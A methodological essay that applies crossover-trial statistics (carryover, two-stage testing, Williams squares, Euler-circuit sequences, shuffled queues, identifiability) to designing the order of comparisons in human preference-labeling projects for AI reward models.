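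$$\text{within-subject estimate: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \qquad \text{first period only: } \frac{2(\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2)}{n} \qquad \text{carryover: } \frac{4(2\sigma_s^2+\sigma^2)}{n}$$

If people differ from one another as much as they vary from one occasion to the next, the variances of the crossover treatment estimate, the treatment estimate from the first period alone, and the carryover estimate are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 12. Suppose a trial is just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a certain treatment difference at the 5% level. Even at the more lenient 10% level, it would have the same chance of detecting carryover only if λ, the difference in carryover between the two treatments, were about three times that treatment difference. Carryover that large would bias the crossover estimate by one and a half times the difference the trial was designed to detect.

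A small trial shows how little the carryover test can settle. *Crossover trials*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, analyzes data from 29 children who wet the bed and took a drug for two weeks and a placebo for two weeks. Children who took the drug first averaged 8.1 dry nights on it and 5.3 on the placebo. Those who took the placebo first averaged 7.7 on it and 8.9 on the drug. The within-subject estimate is 2.0 extra dry nights on the drug, with a standard error of 0.6. The carryover estimate is −3.2, with a standard error of 2.4 (p = 0.20). Its 95% confidence interval runs from −8.2 to 1.8, so the data are compatible with enough carryover to account for the drug's entire apparent benefit.

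A carryover estimate close to zero can be just as uninformative. In the HIV prevention trial without a passive washout, 247 young women used a monthly vaginal ring and daily pills for six months each, in random order. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* reports that consistent use was 7.6 percentage points higher with the ring in the first period and 8.4 points higher in the second. It concludes that carryover is unlikely to alter the result substantially because the two figures are so close. With about 120 women per group, however, the 0.8-point gap has a standard error of at least 9 points, so the data are compatible with no carryover and also with a great deal of it.

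### Testing first and choosing the analysis afterwards

In 1965, Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure for deciding whether to use both periods or only the first. The analyst first tests for carryover, usually at the 10% level because the test has low power. If the result is not significant, the analyst uses both periods and reports the within-subject estimate. If it is significant, the analyst discards the second period and compares the groups in the first, which carryover cannot have affected. The procedure became standard. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, recalls joining a drug company in 1987 whose software ran all the steps and returned a single p-value.

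The painkiller example shows the flaw. Suppose the AB patients happen to score 2 points higher than the BA patients on either drug, nothing carries over, and A's true advantage is 4. The within-subject estimate is correct, but the totals still differ by 4. If that difference is significant, the analyst switches to the first-period difference of 6, which is 2 too high because of the same imbalance that made the totals differ.

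The two statistics are closely related in general. Kabaila and Giri (2008), in *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, give their correlation as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between a patient's two results. When ρ is 0.7, this is 0.92. Senn found the same figure in a simulation of 1,000 trials, each with 24 patients, no treatment difference and no carryover. A test at the 5% level should give about 50 false positives, and the within-subject test gave exactly that. The two-stage procedure gave 91. Of the 99 trials in which the carryover test was significant, 48 then showed a "significant" treatment difference in the first period, where one would expect about five.

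Peter Freeman had worked this out mathematically in 1989 by analyzing the two-stage procedure as a whole. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true treatment difference in 95% of trials. Freeman found that the two-stage interval does so less often even without carryover, and much less often with it. According to Liu and Zhang, he concluded that the procedure is too misleading to be of practical use.

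Liu and Zhang also calculated coverage for a survey experiment in which 453 people rated their support for government spending on "welfare" and on "assistance to the poor", using a three-point scale. With no carryover gap, a two-stage interval would contain the true difference 92.4% of the time. With a gap of 0.19 points, coverage drops to 43.3%. Judging by their standard errors, this is probably because the carryover test would detect a gap of that size only about 35% of the time. Otherwise, the analyst would report an interval centered nearly three standard errors from the true difference.

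Using carryover estimates from another survey experiment, Liu and Zhang show that coverage falls to about 37% as the sample grows, then returns to 95%. It recovers only because the carryover test eventually detects carryover almost every time, so the analyst almost always discards the second period and gains nothing from having collected it.

Koner describes a correction that Senn later proposed, which lowers the level of the first-period test from 5% to 0.5% when the carryover test uses 10%. This controls false positives but leaves the first-period test with very little power. Senn himself advises never using the procedure, and repeated the warning in *Viewpoint* (Senn, 2022) because researchers were still using it more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

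### Preventing carryover or modeling it

In drug trials, the usual way to prevent carryover is a washout. A common rule is to wait more than five half-lives, which leaves at most about 3% of the drug in the body. Senn's *The controversy over the AB/BA design* calls adequate washout the only defense against carryover. But among 83 crossover trials of glaucoma treatments, *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* found that 41% used a washout, 16% explained why they didn't need one, and almost all the rest gave no reason for leaving it out. Only 10% mentioned testing for carryover.

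The washout can also be active, meaning that patients start the second treatment at once but researchers wait until its effect is steady before measuring anything. A labeling team could do something similar by placing filler comparisons between the ones it cares about and discarding the filler labels. The fillers may also influence the labels that follow, but if they are all alike, their effects should at least vary less than the effects they replace. However, using one filler per comparison would double the work.

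The alternative is to let carryover happen and include it in the model. In a plain AB/BA trial this achieves very little. When the textbook chapter adds a carryover term to its analysis of the bed-wetting trial, the estimated benefit falls from 2.04 dry nights to 0.45 and its standard error rises from 0.62 to 1.37. The new estimate is the difference between the groups in the first period. The model now has four parameters for four averages, so it always fits them perfectly and they cannot be used to test it.

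Modeling carryover is easier to justify when researchers also measure each patient before treatment begins. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* (Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues, 2023) simulated trials of 32 patients with this baseline measurement, a true treatment effect of 2 and a carryover of 1. When every pair of a patient's measurements had a correlation of 0.5, the model without a carryover term estimated the treatment effect at 1.5 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time. Adding the term removed the bias and restored coverage to 95%, but it tripled the variance of the estimate, from 0.42 to 1.27, and cut the chance of detecting the effect from 63% to 43%.

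Sparrow and colleagues recommend including the carryover term, but their results also support leaving it out. Mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, was 0.67 without the term and 1.27 with it, so the biased estimate was closer to the truth on average. In this setting, carryover would have to reach about 1.8, almost as large as the treatment effect, before including the term lowered the mean squared error. But when the baseline strongly predicted the first-period result (a correlation of 0.8), the model with a carryover term had no bias and a slightly lower variance than the standard crossover t-test, 0.63 against 0.67.

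Others have argued that moderate carryover is a price worth paying. Willan and Pater (1986), in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, asked how large it must be before a parallel trial, in which each patient gets only one treatment, is more likely to detect a difference. Power depends on the expected estimate divided by its standard error. The crossover estimate shrinks from τ to τ − λ/2, but its standard error is also smaller. Setting the two ratios against each other shows that the crossover analysis wins as long as

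$$\frac{\lambda}{\tau} < 2-\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

Willan (1988), in *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial*, states the condition in this form. The limit on carryover is 0.82 when ρ is 0.3, 1 when ρ is 0.5 and 1.23 when ρ is 0.7. Willan and Pater considered carryover that large unlikely in many situations.

Evidence from surveys, which resemble labeling more than drug trials do, fits that view. Liu and Zhang cite a meta-analysis by Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler in which repeated-measures designs gave effects roughly 20% smaller than designs that measured each person once. Even if carryover caused all of that reduction, λ would be only 0.4 times the treatment effect.

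But the argument is about detecting an effect, and a labeling project also has to estimate its size. If ρ is 0.5 and carryover is at the limit, the crossover estimate is on average half the true difference. The argument also compares designs by number of patients rather than number of measurements. Kabaila and Giri compared designs with the same number of measurements and required 95% coverage whatever the carryover. When they capped the worst-case length of the crossover interval, the design with one measurement per person was better as long as between-person variance was no more than 11.6 times within-person variance.

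Their results also show roughly how much protecting against carryover reduces precision. When the two variances are equal and nothing carries over, assuming equal carryover reduces the squared length of the confidence interval by 75% compared with using the first period alone. Their interval, which stays valid if the assumption is wrong, reduces it by only 15%, so most of the precision of an AB/BA trial comes from that assumption.

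### Extra sequences and periods

Two more sequences, AA and BB, make carryover much easier to see. With the painkillers from before, the average change from the first period to the second would be:

| Sequence | What the change contains | Change in the example |
|---|---|---|
| AA | period + carryover from A | +6 |
| BB | period + carryover from B | +2 |
| AB | period − treatment difference + carryover from A | 0 |
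| BA | period + treatment difference + carryover from B | +8 |

Each comparison uses patients' changes from the first period to the second, so stable differences between patients cancel. AA minus BB gives the carryover difference of 4. AA minus AB gives the treatment difference of 6, because both groups took A first and so carry the same effect into the second period. BA minus BB also gives 6. The treatment estimate doesn't assume equal carryover, but with the same total number of patients, it has four times the variance of the AB/BA estimate that does.

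These calculations assume that the carryover from A is the same whether A or B comes next. Koner notes that this is often unrealistic for drugs, and for consumer tests in which a strongly disliked product lowers the rating of the next one. The calculations also assume that the treatment effect is the same in both periods. If A's advantage changes between periods, AA minus BB includes that change, and separating it from carryover again requires the noisier comparison between groups in the first period.

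A third period can help more than extra sequences. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* points out that repeating the last period of a balanced design makes each treatment follow every treatment, including itself, equally often. For example, AB/BA becomes ABB/BAA. Each patient then receives the same treatment in the second and third periods, but preceded by a different treatment each time. Half the difference between the two groups' changes from the second period to the third therefore estimates the carryover difference, with the same variance as the treatment estimate in an AB/BA trial. Designs for more than two treatments extend this idea.

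### Testing for order effects in labels

A labeling team can easily end up using the two-stage procedure by fitting a model that includes the previous comparison and correcting the labels only if the order effect is significant. The team's test may be better than the one in an AB/BA trial, because each annotator makes many comparisons and the team can study changes within annotators. But a better test does not make the procedure safe. In four-period ABAB/BABA trials, where researchers can also estimate carryover within patients, using a first test to choose the analysis still reduces the coverage of confidence intervals to far below the nominal level.

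Suppose that order shifts a result by exactly one standard error of the team's estimate of that shift. If the team corrects only when a test is significant at the 5% level, it will leave the whole bias in place 83% of the time. In the other 17% of cases, it will correct by about two and a half times the true shift on average, because only unusually large estimates pass the test. The mean squared error is 26% higher under this policy than under always correcting or never correcting, which have the same error here.

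The team should therefore decide how to handle order before it sees the labels. It can randomize or balance the queue so that order rarely favors one response, and choose whether the model will include carryover. It should report the carryover estimate and its confidence interval either way, because a nonsignificant result may only mean that the team had too few labels.

Liu and Zhang also suggest reporting how large the carryover gap would have to be to overturn the conclusion. An estimate that is t standard errors from zero stops being significant at the 5% level once a gap that exaggerates the effect reaches 2(1 − 1.96/|t|) times the estimate, which is 1.35 times at t = 6. In the eight papers they examined, the estimated gaps averaged 0.35 times the effect, while the gaps needed to overturn the results averaged 1.17 times. The same calculation could reassure a team that wants to know which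 of two AI systems people prefer. It is less reassuring for training a reward model, which also learns from the strength of the preference, because carryover can change that strength even when it is too small to change which system wins.

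## Building sequences that balance position and predecessor

With two treatments, a trial can use both possible orders. Four treatments have 24 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million, so researchers pick a small set in which the unwanted effects of order cancel. The usual starting point is a Latin square, a grid in which every treatment appears once in each row and once in each column. Each row is one person's order and each column is a period:

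| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Person 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Person 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each treatment appears once in every period here, so a period effect adds the same amount to all four treatment averages. Carryover isn't balanced in this way, because treatment 2 follows treatment 1 in three of the rows and never follows anything else. Of the 12 ordered pairs of different treatments, four occur three times each and the other eight never occur. If treatment 1 adds 4 points to the treatment after it, like painkiller A in the earlier example, treatment 2's average rises by 3 points and the others do not change, so the comparison between treatments 1 and 2 is off by 3 points.

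### Williams squares

Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* compares this square with another in which each treatment comes immediately before every other treatment exactly once. Williams's *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (1949) gave a general method for building such squares. For an even number of treatments n, the first row is 1, 2, n, 3, n − 1 and so on, alternating between low and high numbers. For four treatments, this is 1, 2, 4, 3. Each new row adds 1 to every number in the row above, except that 4 goes back to 1.

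| | Order | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 2 4 3 | 1→2, 2→4, 4→3 |
| Person 2 | 2 3 1 4 | 2→3, 3→1, 1→4 |
| Person 3 | 3 4 2 1 | 3→4, 4→2, 2→1 |
| Person 4 | 4 1 3 2 | 4→1, 1→3, 3→2 |

All 12 ordered pairs occur once, and each treatment still appears once in every period. The method works because the steps between neighbors in the first row are all different. Counting upward and wrapping from 4 back to 1, the steps are 1 (from 1 to 2), 2 (from 2 to 4) and 3 (from 4 to 3). Adding 1 to the whole row leaves these steps unchanged, so each step occurs once from each of the four starting numbers. The step of 1, for example, produces 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→1. SAS's *The PLAN Procedure* builds the version for six treatments from the row 1 2 6 3 5 4, whose steps are 1, 4, 3, 2 and 5. Its example is a paper mill that tried six concentrations of pulp in sequence.

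The method fails when the number of treatments is odd. With three treatments, the steps would have to be 1 and 2, which add up to a full turn, so the row would be 1 2 1, ending where it began. The steps from 1 to n − 1 add up to n(n − 1)/2, which is a whole number of turns whenever n is odd. Adding a second square that mirrors the first solves the problem. For three treatments, the rows are 123, 231 and 312, then 321, 132 and 213, and every ordered pair occurs twice. A Williams design therefore needs n sequences when n is even and 2n when it is odd. Single squares exist for odd numbers that are not prime, such as 9 and 15, but they require a different construction.

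*Designs to Balance the Effect of Order of Presentation* (MacFie, Bratchell and colleagues, 1989) introduced these squares to hall tests, where consumers taste a series of samples. Doubling the number of sequences is awkward there because organizers can't be sure how many people will come. With five products, pairs of squares give exact balance for 10, 20 or 30 consumers. *Cyclic presentation order designs for consumer research* (Hasted, Buck and Wakeling, 2001) lists sets of three squares that balance together, so exact balance is also possible for 15 or 25 consumers.

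### The bias that remains

In the Williams square, treatments 2, 3 and 4 each follow treatment 1 once in four rows. Treatment 1's 4-point carryover therefore adds 1 point to each of their averages, so comparisons among the three are correct. But treatment 1 never follows itself, so its average doesn't get the extra point and its advantage over each of the others looks 1 point too small.

Kunert and Sailer (2004), in *On Nearly Balanced Designs for Sensory Trials*, prove that if each person tries k products and the analysis ignores carryover, the estimated difference between two products is biased by −1/k times the difference in their carryovers. They warn that balanced designs are "no panacea" and worry that experimenters will rely on them instead of preventing carryover.

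If researchers assign the treatments to the numbers at random, the average bias doesn't depend on whether the design balances predecessors. In the first Latin square, the treatment that follows treatment 1 gains 3 points. Random assignment makes each of the other three treatments equally likely to be in that place, so each gains 1 point on average, the same as in the Williams square. But the Williams square adds 1 point to each of them every time, whereas the first square adds 3 points to one and nothing to the other two.

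Balance therefore reduces the variance that carryover causes. Kunert and Sailer simulated five products on a ten-point scale, gave one of them a carryover of 10 points, and estimated the difference between two of the others. With ten assessors in a balanced design, the variance of that estimate was 0.24 with or without the carryover. In a deliberately unbalanced design, in which 15 assessors tasted three products each, the carryover raised the variance from 0.71 to 5.61.

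Even with the balanced design, the standard analysis treated the carryover as random error and estimated the variance at 3.85 instead of 0.24. The chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point fell from 62% to almost zero. A team that balances its sequences may therefore still need to include carryover in the model, if only to get the right standard errors.

### Letting a treatment follow itself

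The remaining bias disappears in a strongly balanced design, where each treatment follows itself as often as it follows each of the others. One way to build such a design is to repeat the last period, as in the ABB/BAA trial. The Williams rows become 12433, 23144, 34211 and 41322, which contain each of the 16 ordered pairs once. *Change-over designs* (1970) notes that the repeat makes treatment effects and carryover orthogonal, so adding carryover to the model no longer makes the treatment estimates less precise. However, each person receives one treatment twice and the others once.

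Longer sequences avoid that drawback. With two treatments and four periods, the orders ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA are strongly balanced and give everyone each treatment twice. Koner cites a proof that designs with both properties estimate treatment effects and first-order carryover at least as precisely as any other design of the same size. When there are only as many periods as treatments, a Williams square is close to optimal. Koner's bound implies that with four treatments it provides at least 99% of the information that any competing design could.

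Researchers who take many measurements from each person can balance predecessors within a single sequence. Finney and Outhwaite published such serially balanced sequences in the 1950s. Brooks, in *Counterbalancing for serial order carryover effects in experimental condition orders*, reproduces one for six treatments:

1 | 123456 | 613254 | 415263 | 351462 | 243165 | 536421

Its 37 slots contain each of the 36 ordered pairs once. Each block of six also includes every treatment, so the treatments are spread evenly throughout. However, a treatment can follow itself only at the boundary between two blocks. Nonyane and Theobald report in *DesignSequence Page for Sensory Studies* that no such sequence exists for three, four or five treatments, but they found one for every number from 6 to 34.

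### Sixteen pairs in a circle

Brooks avoids this gap by dropping the blocks and treating the problem as route planning. Each treatment is a point with an arrow to every point, including itself, so four treatments give 16 arrows, one for each ordered pair. An Euler circuit is a route that follows every arrow exactly once and returns to its start. One exists here because as many arrows enter each point as leave it. The treatments along the route form a de Bruijn sequence, a circular sequence that contains every ordered pair once.

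The Williams square for four treatments already supplies most of such a circuit. Its first row, 1243, ends with 3, and its third row, 3421, begins with 3 and ends with 1. Joined end to end, they make a circle of eight, 1 2 4 3 3 4 2 1, in which the joins add the pairs 3→3 and 1→1. The second and fourth rows make another circle, 2 3 1 4 4 1 3 2, whose joins add 4→4 and 2→2. To merge the circles, follow the first one as far as treatment 2, go all the way around the second until it returns to its starting 2, and then finish the first:

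1 2 3 1 4 4 1 3 2 2 4 3 3 4 2 1

The last 1 leads back to the first. The table shows the slot that completes each ordered pair, and every number from 1 to 16 appears once.

| Previous treatment | Then 1 | Then 2 | Then 3 | Then 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 16 | 10 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| 4 | 7 | 15 | 12 | 6 |

A real queue has a beginning, so the researcher places one extra item from treatment 1 in front, making 17 slots, and leaves that item out of the analysis. Position is also nearly balanced, since treatment 1 has an average slot of 7 in the circle and the other three average 9. Using four people makes this balance exact if each new person's sequence adds 1 to every treatment number in the previous person's, as in the Williams square, because every treatment then occupies every slot once.

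For longer sequences, the researcher draws several copies of every arrow before looking for a route. *The endless visuomotor calibration of reach-to-grasp actions*, a study of how people reach for objects, used four distances and 145 trials, so that each of the 16 ordered pairs occurred nine times. Every participant had a different sequence.

The first item after a break loses its planned predecessor. *The representation of object concepts across the brain*, an experiment with monkeys, split a sequence into runs of 17 trials and began each run by repeating the last trial of the previous run. A labeling project could start each session with an extra comparison of the same type as the last one in the previous session. This restores the immediate predecessor, but not anything the annotator forgot between sessions.

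All these sequences balance only the immediately preceding item. According to Penn State's course page, if first-order carryover is negligible, longer-range carryover usually is too. But Brooks describes experiments on judging loudness in which people's answers moved toward the previous tone and away from earlier ones, in some studies as far as five back. With four treatments, balancing the previous two items takes a manageable 66 slots, but balancing the previous five takes 4,101.

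No order can balance a lasting change of strategy. In Brooks's example, people see patterns with words hidden in them, and in one condition the letters are plainly visible. After one such trial, a participant may look for letters in every later pattern. Likewise, an annotator who finds one invented citation may check every citation for the rest of the day.

### When nobody can try everything

Tasters become less sensitive as they tire. Deppe (2004), in *Designs for Sensory Multi-Session Trials with Preparation Constraints*, describes two ways food researchers deal with this. A trained panel, usually of 8 to 20 people, can taste all the products over several sessions, or each person can taste only some of them. With several sessions, a product's score may depend on what else is in the session, so Deppe recommends including as many products as possible in each one.

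The second approach leads to balanced incomplete block designs, in which the same number of tasters judge each pair of products. BSI's *Sensory analysis methodology balanced incomplete block designs* gives a standard method for trials with more samples than one person can judge reliably in a session. In 1952, Patterson published versions that also balance predecessors. *Universal optimality of Patterson's crossover designs* (2005) proves that these are the most precise within a broad class of designs that never give a person the same treatment twice in a row.

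Exact balance can require many assessors. Suppose that 30 assessors each taste five of ten products. Each assessor's set contains ten pairs of products, for a total of 300. There are 45 possible pairs, so each would have to appear 6.67 times, which is impossible. The 120 consecutive pairs can't be divided evenly among the 90 possible ordered pairs either. At least 90 assessors are needed for all the counts, including those for position, to be whole numbers.

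Researchers therefore use computers to search for designs that come close to balance. Kunert and Sailer tested one that Périnel and Pagès had proposed for this case of ten products, 30 assessors and five tastings per assessor. A 10-point carryover from one product raised the variance of a comparison between two other products from 0.17 to 0.52, a threefold increase, compared with eightfold in the unbalanced design. But when the carryover came from one of the two products being compared, the estimate was off by 2 points, and the test found a difference in the expected direction 51% of the time even though none existed. Near-balance can't remove this bias, and neither can exact balance if no product ever follows itself.

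Incomplete designs also make it harder to find groups of people with different tastes. In simulations for Compusense's *The effect of an incomplete block design on consumer segmentation* (2010), one method could find such groups reliably only when they differed on more variables than there were missing treatments. Every preference-labeling project is an incomplete design, so if annotators disagree because some value caution and others value directness, small and barely overlapping sets of comparisons will make that difficult to see.

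### Balancing classes instead of items

Balancing individual comparisons is impractical for a project with 10,000 of them. A Williams square would include each of the almost 100 million ordered pairs once, but it would need 10,000 annotators to each label every comparison.

Brooks describes the same obstacle in questionnaires. A question that appears once can come immediately before only one other question, so no single questionnaire can balance predecessors. But if several questions measure the same thing, the researcher can treat them as one condition and balance the conditions. A labeling team can do this with classes of comparisons. Two yes-or-no features give four classes:

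| Class | Difference between the responses | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close | Ordinary |
| 2 | Close | Sensitive |
| 3 | Clear | Ordinary |
| 4 | Clear | Sensitive |

The circle of 16 then determines the class in each slot, and the software draws a comparison at random from that class. Twelve turns around the circle take 192 slots plus the lead-in, and every ordered pair of classes occurs 12 times in each annotator's queue.

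The random draw matters because comparisons in the same class still differ. If the team always placed its hardest medical question after a clear, ordinary comparison, it couldn't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the preceding comparison. Random draws give every comparison the same chance of following each class, though each label still includes any carryover from the comparison before it.

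The team must fix the classes before labeling begins. It could use an existing reward model's scores to decide which comparisons are close, and a classifier or a quick human check to decide which topics are sensitive. It should not use annotator disagreement to identify close comparisons, because carryover may have caused the disagreement. The classes would then depend partly on the queue order they are meant to balance.

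Classes are useful only if they reflect the properties that cause carryover. The evidence from ratings suggests that carryover depends on how similar neighboring items are and on what the earlier item makes people notice. If carryover comes mainly from very long responses, balancing close and clear comparisons won't balance its effects, although the random draws will still spread them evenly on average.

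Some projects have few enough treatments for finer balance. Eight AI systems make 28 matchups, and a sequence containing every ordered pair of matchups has 785 slots, or about four days' work at 200 comparisons a day. Nonyane and Theobald point to a study of neural activity that used a sequence with 28 treatments. Sports schedulers face a related problem, since a team benefits if its opponents have always just played the strongest team. *Some problems in paired comparisons and goodness of fit for logistic regression* (Butler, 1997) reviews tournament schedules that balance this carryover exactly or approximately, along with home and away games.

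Classes are rarely the same size. If 5% of comparisons are sensitive, giving both classes equal numbers of slots would soon exhaust the sensitive ones. Brooks's arrows allow other proportions as long as each point has as many arrows entering as leaving. For example, a circular sequence of 16 comparisons can contain one sensitive→sensitive pair, three sensitive→ordinary, three ordinary→sensitive and nine ordinary→ordinary. A quarter of the comparisons are then sensitive, and a quarter of each class follows a sensitive one, so carryover still adds the same average amount to both classes.

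### Balance or plain randomization

Shuffling each annotator's queue is simpler. In a random queue of four equally common classes, the expected count for a given ordered pair is 12 in 192 transitions, and the actual count typically differs by three or four. Over 50 annotators, the expected total is 600, and the actual total typically differs by about 25, or 4%. Balancing the queues removes this variation, but the variation has very little effect on the results of a large project.

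Suppose that comparisons in one class shift the log-odds of choosing the longer response in the next comparison by 0.4. In a balanced queue, this adds 0.1 to the average for every class. In a shuffled queue, some classes follow the influential one more often than others, which typically changes the difference between two class averages by about 0.035 for one annotator. But with only 48 labels per class from that annotator, the randomness of yes-or-no choices gives that difference a standard error of about 0.41, so perfect balance would reduce its variance by less than 1%. Kunert and Sailer found large gains, but with a carryover as large as the whole rating scale and a panel of 15 people.

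Controlling the order is more valuable when the team needs to observe a rare pair of classes. If 5% of comparisons are sensitive, one sensitive comparison follows another in about 1 of every 400 transitions in a shuffled queue. That gives about 25 such pairs in 10,000 labels, which is too few to measure carryover between sensitive comparisons. The circle with nine ordinary→ordinary pairs would produce 625 such pairs in the same number of labels, if the team had enough sensitive comparisons or could show the same ones to several annotators.

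Equal counts can still give unequal precision when the outcome is a choice. The information a label gives about a shift in log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of choosing a given response. This product is 0.21 when p is 69% but only 0.05 when p is 95%, so a team needs four or five times as many labels from the clearer comparisons to measure the same shift with the same precision. *Bayesian Crossover Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2016) similarly notes that Williams squares, which are optimal under certain conditions for normally distributed measurements, may not be optimal in general.

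Structured sequences are also easier to predict. If every block of four contains each class once in random order, someone who keeps track can guess the next class correctly 52% of the time, against 25% in a fully random queue. Short balanced blocks would therefore give annotators the same reason to alternate that the loan officers had, although few would keep track deliberately and they can't tell whether a comparison is close before reading it. Euler circuits help because the software can draw a new one for each annotator. Brooks counts 331,776 such sequences for four classes, including different starting points. Drawing one route through 12 copies of every arrow is better than repeating the same circuit 12 times, because the remaining choices become predictable only near the end of the queue.

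The two approaches also depend differently on assumptions about carryover. Most theory behind balanced designs assumes that a treatment leaves the same effect whatever comes next. *CrossCarry* (2023), which documents software for analyzing crossover trials, cites examples from drug research in which this assumption made estimates worse. In annotation, a sensitive comparison might strongly affect another sensitive one but not a question about spreadsheets. A sequence with all 16 ordered pairs can account for such differences because the team can compute a separate average for each pair and then weight every predecessor equally. A Williams square can't provide all these averages because it has no data on a class that follows itself.

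If carryover lasts longer than one comparison, first-order balance may not cancel it, whereas shuffling spreads effects of any length evenly on average. Shuffling also tolerates annotators who stop early. A balanced sequence loses its exact balance when someone leaves partway through, but the damage is usually modest. When Kunert and Sailer removed one of the ten assessors from their balanced design, a huge carryover effect tripled the variance, which it had left unchanged in the full design, but their test still did not produce too many false positives.

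A team can combine planning and randomization by drawing a random circuit of classes for each annotator and random comparisons within each class. This gives exact first-order balance between classes and leaves everything else to chance. The software is simple, but the benefit depends on the project. If a team only wants to keep order from favoring particular responses, shuffling the queue works almost as well. A team that wants to measure carryover between particular classes has good reason to plan the sequence, especially if those classes are rare or it wants to measure carryover within a single annotator.

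## What randomly ordered preference data identify

Many projects will only shuffle each annotator's queue. The resulting labels contain information about some sequence effects but not others. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data from the same design, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. Collecting more labels of the same kind can help a project measure an identifiable effect, but not one that is unidentifiable.

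### A label for every possible history

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment by comparing potential outcomes, the results that the same person would have with and without it. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) extends this idea to a single subject who receives a sequence of treatments. Its data come from a hedge fund that randomly assigned its trades to human traders or computer algorithms. The outcome in any period may depend on every treatment up to then, so a choice of two treatments in each period gives 2 potential outcomes in the first period, 4 in the second and 8 in the third. The experimenter observes one outcome per period, or 3 of these 14.

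In a queue, let q₁ stand for the comparison in slot 1 and the sides on which its responses appear, q₂ for the same in slot 2, and so on. The choice that annotator i would make in slot t is then

$$Y_{i,t}(q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_t)$$

Even if only four classes of comparison matter, slot 10 has 4¹⁰ (more than a million) possible histories, and each annotator experiences one of them.

This notation relies on two assumptions. The first is that an annotator's label depends only on that annotator's own queue. Bojinov, Rambachan and Shephard (2020), in *Panel Experiments and Dynamic Causal Effects*, assume the same for experiments with many subjects. This assumption fails if annotators discuss hard cases in a group chat. The second is that later comparisons can't affect earlier labels. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, consider a ride-hailing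 company that switches a whole city between two pricing rules at random. Passengers don't know the next hour's price, so it can't influence them. Annotators can't see the next comparison either, but a back button that lets them revise old labels would break the assumption.

A third assumption limits how far back the history matters. If carryover lasts at most m slots, then

$$Y_{i,t}(q_1, \ldots, q_t) = Y_{i,t}(q_{t-m}, \ldots, q_t)$$

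The effect of surge pricing, for example, typically disappears after an hour or two. If only the previous comparison can affect the current choice (m = 1) and there are four classes, the million histories in slot 10 reduce to 16, one for each ordered pair of classes. The slot number t remains in the formula, so choices can still change with position. The assumption that earlier comparisons have no effect is the hardest to defend for annotators, since one comparison can change their strategy for the rest of the day.

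*Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference* (2017) deals with experiments in which one subject's treatment may affect another's outcome. The effect of a treatment is then ambiguous, because it depends on what everyone else received. The paper resolves this by averaging the effect over all the assignments that the experiment could have produced. For a queue, an analyst can likewise estimate a pair's order-averaged preference, which is the probability that an annotator chooses A over B, averaged over all the slots and histories that the shuffle could have given that pair. If order has no effect, this equals the ordinary preference.

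*Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) points out that such an average depends on the distribution of assignments behind it, so the mix of comparisons in the queue helps determine what the project measures. Suppose annotators choose A over B 69% of the time after an ordinary comparison, but only 45% of the time after a request for something dangerous. If dangerous requests make up 5% of the queue, the order-averaged preference for A is 68%. If they make up 25%, it is 63%. Each figure is correct for its own queue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly describe preference labels as an average over the states that annotators were in. If one state is common throughout a project, collecting more labels doesn't remove its influence.

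### Three ways to order the same comparisons

Suppose that 50 annotators label the same 200 comparisons, and that the software draws the sides separately for each annotator. Suppose also that the analyst wants to know what makes annotators choose the longer response. A simple model is

$$\text{log-odds of choosing the longer response} = d_c + p_t + \kappa_k$$

Here d is the usual advantage of the longer response in comparison c, p is the effect of being in slot t, and κ is the carryover from a predecessor of class k. The values of p across the queue form the position curve.

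If all annotators share one order, comparison 37 always appears in slot 37 and always follows comparison 36. The labels then determine only the sum of the three terms, however many annotators there are. The analyst learns how people judge each pair after one particular history, not the order-averaged preference. Using more orders would help. Mathur and colleagues analyzed data with 12 shared orders, and Beck and colleagues analyzed data with 60, which limits what those data can show about order.

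The side effect is still identifiable with a shared order, because half of the annotators see the longer response of comparison 37 on the left and half see it on the right. If everyone also saw each response on the same side, the side effect could not be separated from the effect of the responses either.

When each annotator gets an independent random order, every comparison is equally likely to land in any slot and to follow any other comparison. The comparisons in slot 150 are therefore the same on average as those in slot 5, so a difference in choices between the two slots must come from position. The analyst can also compare labels that follow a sensitive comparison with labels that follow an ordinary one, because chance decided which kind came before each label. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) gives a general form of this design, in which each unit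 has its own series of coin flips and the estimated lagged effects are unbiased.

Annotators can disagree more when each sees the items in a different order. Gailit and colleagues gave each annotator the texts in a separate random order, and suggest that the different contexts may partly explain why the scores differed. A shared order would have hidden this source of error, because every annotator would have scored each text in the same context.

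The classes of successive comparisons also have to be nearly uncorrelated. Bojinov and colleagues analyze regressions that give each subject a separate baseline, and find that these regressions misestimate the current treatment's effect if there is carryover and successive treatments are correlated. In a full shuffle of 200 comparisons, that correlation is negligible. But if every block of four slots contains each class once, a class rarely follows itself, and the correlation is −0.25. If one class has a carryover of 0.4 and the regression omits it, the estimate of that class's own effect will be 0.1 too low.

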